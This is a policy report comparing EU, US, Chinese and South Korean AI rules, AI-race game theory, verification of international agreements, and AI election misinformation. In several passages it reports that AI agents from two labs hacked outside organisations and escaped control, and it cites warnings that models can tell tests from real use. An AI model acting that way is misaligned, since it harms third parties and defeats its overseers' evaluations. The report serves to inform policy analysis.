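Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever people use the models for. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", for which DEKRA, a German testing company, gives 10²⁵ operations as the reference threshold. The chatbot's model is well above that, so its maker must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a licence to release it.

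Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* describes the code as covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The law therefore covers both rival agendas, addressing biased hiring through the high-risk tier and loss of control through the duties on the most capable models.

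The chatbot must also tell people they are dealing with AI, and its output, including text, must carry a mark that software can detect. A chatbot released in December must mark its output from the start, because the grace period until 2 December applied only to products already on the market before 2 August 2026.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations during the summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports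 that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

The Commission may not have the power to punish these escapes. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them at all. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't obviously fit that definition. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Act doesn't cover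 the escapes, it is weakest during development, when a company first finds out what a new model can do.

### The bank in Europe

The chatbot is a limited-risk product, but ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. Under European Commission guidance on Article 25 of the Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would then have a provider's duties as well as a user's. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of a firm whose staff start screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot even though Microsoft has forbidden it. A lawyer it quotes calls the provision a "massive time bomb", because companies could become providers without realising it.

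The bank needs information that only the chatbot's maker has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the bank access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, so a line in the terms of use could leave the bank responsible for a model it cannot examine.

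A high-risk provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and assess the system against the Act's requirements before using it. An employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system. None of these duties apply yet, because the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that, in practice, each country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its national authority.

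The delay may last longer for some systems, because the high-risk duties will apply to a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a tool before then and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the duties indefinitely. This may be harder with a chatbot whose maker keeps replacing the underlying model. The bank must still follow EU data protection law, which limits fully automated decisions, and national laws against discrimination.

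In this case, the duties aimed at loss of control are in force, while the specific duties on biased hiring are not. But the Omnibus also addressed short-term risks by banning AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems not designed for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. The chatbot's maker therefore has to check for this risk before release.

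### The United States

No federal law requires the company to test or register the chatbot before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead asks agencies to design a voluntary process. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit, and it does not address bias or loss of control.

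The law firm Ropes & Gray argues that the order matters more than "voluntary" suggests, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-run review window. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond establishing whether a model is covered. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has separate agreements to evaluate models from five leading companies, and it is unclear whether those evaluations will be linked to the order's review. A company can legally decline to take part, but it may find it harder to win government business.

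Binding rules in the United States come from individual states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act is due to add a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. A second California law requires hidden marks on AI-made images, video and audio, but not text.

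Other state and city laws apply to the bank. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants when they use AI in hiring, and it prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires an automated tool for screening candidates to have had an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses it. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 also applies to employers that discriminate through software. But the United States has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk tier, so the bank's duties depend on where the job is.

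The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June 2026 that the department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had postponed before it could take effect. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so each law stands until the state legislature changes it, a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

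### China

China has no single AI law either, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes. Regulators have issued separate rules for particular kinds of service. The most important for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023.

A company must do more before release in China than in the European Union or the United States. It has to carry out a security assessment. It must also make two filings, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*: one for the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and one for the generative service with its provincial office. In practice, filing works like a licence, because a service cannot open to the public until officials have accepted the filing. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*,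 48 new services and 46 applications or functions completed the process in January and February 2026.

The assessment mostly tests what the chatbot will say. Under technical requirements from 2024, the provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, comes first on the list of risks to test for, which also includes discrimination and privacy violations. The requirements also warn providers about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but they set no test for either.

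Since 1 September 2025, China has required two labels on AI-generated content. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) describes one as explicit, for people to see, and the other as hidden in the file. According to an official whose account is summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the labels are meant to show what AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. They also help the authorities trace content, whereas the EU's marks only have to show that it is artificial.

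China's separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real names, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A chatbot that imitates a human personality may also fall under measures on human-like AI services, which, according to Digital Policy Alert, took effect on 15 July 2026.

A provider that finds illegal content after release must stop producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can also suspend the service, which may hurt a chatbot company more than a fine.

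The bank faces fewer AI-specific rules than the chatbot's maker, because the generative AI measures do not cover organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. But China's personal data law requires the bank to assess the impact on applicants beforehand and to keep its automated decisions fair and transparent. Applicants can ask for an explanation and refuse a significant decision made solely by a machine. Employment law also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex and ethnicity.

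### South Korea

South Korea has combined parts of the European and American approaches. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a single law like the EU's and treats hiring as a "high-impact" use that requires risk management and human oversight. It also imposes safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and requires providers to label generated content. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could easily afford that fine, so its willingness to comply depends more on its reputation and its relations with the government.

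### Can one product satisfy all three?

The table compares the main duties in December 2026.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk assessment and documentation; no licence | Federal access optional; published framework and model report in California | Security assessment and two filings, which work like a licence |
| Labels | Notice that the user is dealing with AI; machine-readable marks, including on text | No general federal rule; hidden marks on images, video and audio in California | Visible and hidden labels, including on text |
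| Incident reports | To the AI Office | To California's emergency office | To the cyberspace authorities |
| Inspection | AI Office for the chatbot; national authorities for the bank | No general AI inspector; the state attorney general enforces California's law | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| Main penalties | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation of California's frontier law | Suspension; up to 5 per cent of turnover or 50 million yuan for serious data violations |
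| Screening applicants | High-risk duties from December 2027; data protection and equality law now | Civil rights law, plus state and city rules | Personal data and employment law |

The EU, American and Chinese systems have more in common than their diplomatic disagreements suggest. Each has a way to examine powerful models before release, though the American federal process is voluntary. Each also has rules, at some level of government, on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In all three, a bank is responsible if its hiring discriminates.

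The rules differ in detail even where they share an aim. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert database, coded 70 requirements in 11 national and regional AI rulebooks. They found that China and the EU both pursue fairness through rules on discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation while the EU adds human oversight. Their data predate the Omnibus and China's labelling rules, but the chatbot case shows the same pattern.

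The rules differ even on incident reporting, which governments widely support in principle. If the chatbot, acting as an agent, broke into another company's servers and the breach was serious, the EU's code of practice would call for a first report within five days. China's cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a major incident. In California, the company behind the chatbot might not have to report the break-in at all if nobody was hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a biased hiring tool could trigger a report there once the high-risk duties apply. California's frontier law has no such category.

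These differences are expensive but manageable. The company can send three reports and satisfy the labelling rules by putting every required mark on its output. Other conflicts are harder to solve with a single product. A chatbot trained to refuse political questions in China would be of little use to a European newspaper, and would be unlikely to meet the US government's requirement that the language models it buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. Checking every user's real name, as China requires, would be hard to justify under the EU rule that companies collect no more personal data than they need.

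The company therefore has to build a separate version for China or stay out. Fritz and Giardini warn that such choices split the market and most hurt small firms, which have less money for compliance. They cite Meta's delayed launch of AI tools in the EU and OpenAI's withdrawal from China in 2024. OpenAI's withdrawal is weak evidence that divergent rules drive firms away. The company had never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and it was cutting off developers there who used its models at a time of growing rivalry between the US and Chinese governments. Meta did blame European regulation, but it later launched its assistant in the EU with fewer features.

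## Why have governments not agreed on common rules?

Common rules would spare companies the cost of building separate products for separate markets, and no government wants a laboratory in another country to lose control of a dangerous system. Researchers' explanations for the lack of agreement range from rivalry between states to the number of forums. These explanations can all be true, but they imply different remedies. If rivalry is the obstacle, an agreement has to change what a state gains by breaking it, but if governments mean different things by "AI safety", they first need to understand what the others mean.

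### Competition

A government that slows its own companies may hand the lead to a rival. In March 2026, the White House warned that a patchwork of rules across American states would give China an advantage, according to *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes similar reasoning in China, where the government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

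*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the problem as a game between two countries that each want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work of economic or military value. Each country either holds back or races, which means putting less effort into managing risk. If either one races, it puts both at risk, because a disaster would hurt everyone.

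Suppose coming first is worth 12 points and coming second is worth 2. A country that holds back while its rival races has a one-in-five chance of coming first, and the shared loss from racing is 2 points. The table shows each country's average result, with country A's points first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gets A 8 instead of 7 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 2 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 5 each, although they would each get 7 if both held back.

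If the shared harm from racing rises to 4, a country that races alone gets 6, which is less than the 7 it would get from joint restraint. Neither country then has a reason to break a joint pause. But each would still race if it expected the other to, because it would get 3 by racing too and 0 by holding back. With these numbers, the countries face a coordination problem once the shared harm passes 3, and they can solve it if they trust each other. Governments' views of how dangerous AI is therefore affect both how much they want an agreement and whether it can hold.

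*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses any level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

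Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, so the cut also adds ε/*n* to its risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (*n*) or their hostility (*e*) increases. It rises with μ, because skill matters more than risk-taking when μ is high.

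Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

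In all four cases, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to neglect safety, and a team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win without taking risks. The zeros reflect how simplified the model is, since nobody expects ignorance to make a real race perfectly safe.

Both models leave out a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues have their teams choose only once, and the teams cannot make agreements or punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country in second place might benefit from copying the leader, and that small accidents might turn the public against a government that races. They also analyse a version in which countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. In that version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off, because the countries have more to lose if cooperation breaks down.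 Rapid progress could therefore make governments both more afraid of disaster and less willing to wait.

### Would a rational state race?

Some researchers reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing claim, a race could also provoke a war between great powers or end in loss of control of the AI. They conclude that a state that wants to survive should prefer joint restraint, and they call the situation a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

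Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state would have to fear loss of control before it paused. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure what it would take to win, their formulas give two thresholds. A state keeps to a joint pause if it considers loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. It pauses while its rival races only if it considers loss of control almost nine times as bad as victory is good. Between those thresholds, both states would rather pause together, but neither would pause if it expected the other to race.

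Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards a pause. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed it. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the summits shifted their focus away from safety. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

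Company leaders have also shown interest in slowing down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the leading system gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is stable but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, because each firm does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

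Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress, but they modelled a single contest, where a team can use that knowledge only to see how close its rivals are. In a continuing relationship, each side can also use it to catch the other cheating.

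A government that looks only at the next step may not notice the dilemma. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players each earn 2 points a round, while two careful players each earn 1, but recklessness builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, careful players can expect 59 points each, and reckless players 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Caution therefore gives a higher expected score once the risk passes about 13 per cent, even though recklessness looks better in every round.

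### Verification

States can trust each other more easily if each can check what the other is doing. Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims and checking that the state has no large undeclared computing.

To check declared computing, inspectors would need to know which model, data and code a data centre used. They could then run agreed tests, for example on whether the model helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Security features inside the chips could record their work. Devices on the network could compare the data passing between chips with the declared task, and power meters could help show whether a data centre had done more than it reported. To find undeclared computing, states would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence agencies.

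Verification methods that rely on people could start soonest, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that secret data centres would be hard to detect and recommends tracking the chips.

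Even then, inspectors could not check everything. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller projects would go unchecked. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a certain level on a test, but not that the test measured the real danger. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A state therefore could not be sure that a rival's model was safe, even with full access to it.

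Politics is also an obstacle. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Technical methods of checking are supposed to protect such secrets, but the two rivals would have to trust the same equipment.

However, poor verification does not explain why governments lack common rules on labelling or incident reporting, where cheating would bring little strategic advantage. Nor has poor verification stopped governments from making promises. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to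 keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### One phrase, different meanings

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the European Union, the United States and China mean different things when they say they want AI to be safe. The researchers collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and mapped which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. They measured how closely two terms were linked with a score that is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together.

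In the European texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "health" (0.52). In the American texts, it was linked to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments alone cannot reconcile the three systems.

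The American result is based on very little text. The analysis used overlapping windows of 15 words, so a word that occurs once normally appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each have a published count of 15, which suggests that each occurred only once in the processed American texts. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, so the link there is much better supported. Part of the American material also describes a policy that no longer applies, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

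Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do. In practice, the three systems overlap considerably, including on labelling and discrimination. The difference in meaning matters most for political speech, which China treats as an AI safety issue and the other two largely do not.

A shared vocabulary would resolve little of the disagreement between governments. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments still disagree about who should govern the technology.

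### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing any new technology. Governments can easily change its course early on, when they do not know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, companies and users depend on it and changing course is hard. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed to harm.

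Governments have made both mistakes. Chesterman recalls that the American computer crime law of 1984, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. With social media, governments waited two decades and are still struggling with the harm. The EU's AI Act has had both problems. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models in a hurry. They later postponed the rules for high-risk uses.

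The dilemma explains why a government might hesitate, but not why governments disagree, since they all face the same uncertainty. A government can still act early by passing rules that expire unless it renews them, or by first requiring companies to report accidents, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

Some writers think only a disaster will break the deadlock. Chesterman observes that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. Chatham House also says lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis. But a crisis does not guarantee quick results, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, began work 12 years after Hiroshima.

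### The people who would have to agree

Proposals for global rules often describe what "we" should do. Chesterman criticizes Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) for this. The book, which examines how such rules might develop, uses "we" more than 400 times in more than 600 pages. Chesterman agrees with Maas that the world needs better rules, but objects that Maas does not explain why the people with power over AI would create them.

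Much of that power belongs to a few companies, which decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments promised that their own digital technology laws would respect human rights but only "called on" companies to respect them. According to Chesterman, technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

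Governments also have far less money and expertise to devote to AI than the companies do. Chatham House reports that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators therefore often depend on what the companies tell them. Poorer countries need American or Chinese technology, and many put access to it ahead of strict rules.

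Governments do have power over AI companies, however. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, China decides which chatbots may be released to the public, and the EU can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover. Whether governments use such powers depends heavily on political will. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration had the same powers but declined to enforce the new rule and moved to rescind it.

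AI companies sometimes support limits. Several of their leaders have backed limiting the pace of frontier AI development, which no firm could safely do alone. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms, which can afford to comply with rules that would burden a newcomer. Companies could have both motives, so their support for regulation is weak evidence that the rules would be good.

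### Too many forums?

Governments can choose whichever forum suits them from the hundred-plus institutions in Geith's inventory, but small countries lack the resources to attend them all. If everyone negotiated at the UN instead, Chatham House warns, its habit of seeking consensus may reduce an agreement to whatever the least willing member accepts.

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that one central institution would have more political weight, work more efficiently and make it harder for states to pick whichever forum suits them. But it could also be slow and hard to change, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than a scattered system, which might become coordinated on its own. Chesterman considers Maas's later version of this argument optimistic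 at a time when international law has so little authority.

Several forums may also suit AI because it has both civilian and military uses. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects states to cooperate on commercial AI while competing over systems for defence and intelligence. The paper compares this to the EU and Russia, which kept trading energy after their security relations broke down. But that trade did not increase trust on either side, so cooperation on technical standards might not lead to limits on military systems.

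Full harmonisation would be a mistake in any case. A single world rule on what chatbots may say would have to satisfy both Chinese censors and American courts. Different national rules also let governments learn from one another's mistakes, and a mistake in a global rule would be hard to undo. Countries can usually set their own rules for harms that stay mostly within their borders, such as those from a biased hiring tool.

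The case for common rules is stronger when one country's failure endangers others, as with an AI agent that attacks foreign computers or a model that helps people make biological weapons. National rules offer limited protection against such dangers, and companies can move an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Governments therefore need a short list of shared minimum rules more than they need one law for everything.

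### Which explanations fit 2026?

The September agreement between the United States and China is consistent with rivalry being a reason for the lack of common rules. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and promised a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. These steps lower the risk of an accident without slowing either country's AI industry, and neither government offered to limit how it trains or releases models.

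But the United States and China were already rivals in 2023 and 2024, when they both signed the Bletchley Declaration and let each other's proposals pass at the UN. The biggest change afterwards was the new government in Washington. The Trump administration voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel, although the panel cannot slow down any American company. The administration objects partly to international authority as such, and a model in which states choose only between racing and holding back does not account for that. Roussel and colleagues concede that their model leaves out domestic politics, where a government may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest.

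Chesterman's argument about power fits the Call for Control, because the two countries that are home to most of the leading AI companies did not sign it. Timing explains less. AI agents escaped during the summer, which gave governments clearer evidence of danger, and within months world leaders were discussing it at the Security Council. They issued appeals and promised a hotline, but agreed on no binding rule. The incidents may have been too small to count as the crisis that Chesterman and Chatham House have in mind.

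Verification has not really been tested as an obstacle, because the United States and China have not negotiated a limit that either would need to check. It could become the main obstacle as soon as they do. The year's events give the least support to two other explanations, that governments define terms differently and that there are too many forums. In the UN committee vote in November, most of the reported objections concerned procedure, and none concerned the meaning of "safety". The American government has rejected global governance of AI at a summit and at the Security Council, so merging the forums would probably not have changed its position.

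## What harm do AI misinformation and bias do now, and what can national rules not reach?

Without common rules, people misled or treated unfairly by an AI system depend mainly on their own country's law. That law can usually reach a local employer, but it may not reach a foreign company or a stranger abroad who uses that company's product.

"AI misinformation" covers several problems. People use AI to make false content, such as a video of a politician saying something they never said. Chatbots also give wrong answers to honest questions, and they can change people's minds with either accurate or false claims.

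### False content

American campaigns used far more AI in the November 2026 midterm elections than in 2024. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending rose more than 3,000-fold and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Such totals are rough. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and AI visuals in the ads the project already tracks. This method can miss a convincing fake with no disclaimer, so the report describes its September count of 164 ads as a minimum.

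Many of these ads are not meant to fool anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* found no deceptive intent in half of the AI uses it examined from the 2024 elections.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have decided the midterms. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) comes to the same view of foreign interference. But election results are weak evidence of the ads' effect, because most of the ads came from the side that lost and may have won it some votes in a bad year.

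Experts said much the same about 2024. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, they said the AI-generated claims that spread furthest supported existing stories. Donald Trump and JD Vance did not need AI to spread the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets.

Fakes may do more harm to trust than to vote counts. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries more about politicians dismissing real recordings as fake than about people believing fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out that viewers who know an ad is fake may still come away disliking the person in it. If so, the labels that the EU, China and California require will remove only part of the harm.

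Chatbots are little help in telling real media from fake. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular ones between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

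The argument about trust is plausible, but so far it depends more on expert opinion than on measurement. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, adds that people could lose faith in elections because they think politicians are using AI to meddle, even if this rarely happens. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes could then cause some of that loss of faith.

### Wrong answers

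*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested how often chatbots give voters correct and complete answers. It put 20 questions about each of ten American states to six chatbots, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026. Three-quarters of the questions were ordinary ones about voting, and the rest contained a false or misleading claim.

In English, 71 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were broadly correct but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline. About 12 per cent were outdated or wrong, including two answers in which Meta's chatbot gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of its answers accurate and complete, and Meta's chatbot did worst, with 61 per cent.

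Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found most answers on voting procedures and eligibility to be accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Much of the gap between this result and the ten-state test probably comes from the scoring. If only outdated and wrong answers count as errors, the chatbots in that test were right about 88 per cent of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states where election rules had changed or were in dispute, which makes mistakes more likely. They asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer apps.

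The chatbots were better at resisting false claims, and none of the six endorsed the misleading claims in English more than 4 per cent of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a different test, in which chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time.

Only 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election, so wrong answers probably affected few votes. But a person who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer loses their vote. A fairly simple remedy is for chatbots to direct voters to official election information. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI did so less than half the time. A country or an American state could try to require this by law without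 any other government's agreement.

### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

Chatbots can now out-argue some of the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

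The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than that. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study their old conversations and see how the AI would have replied in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

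The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

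In another of the experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

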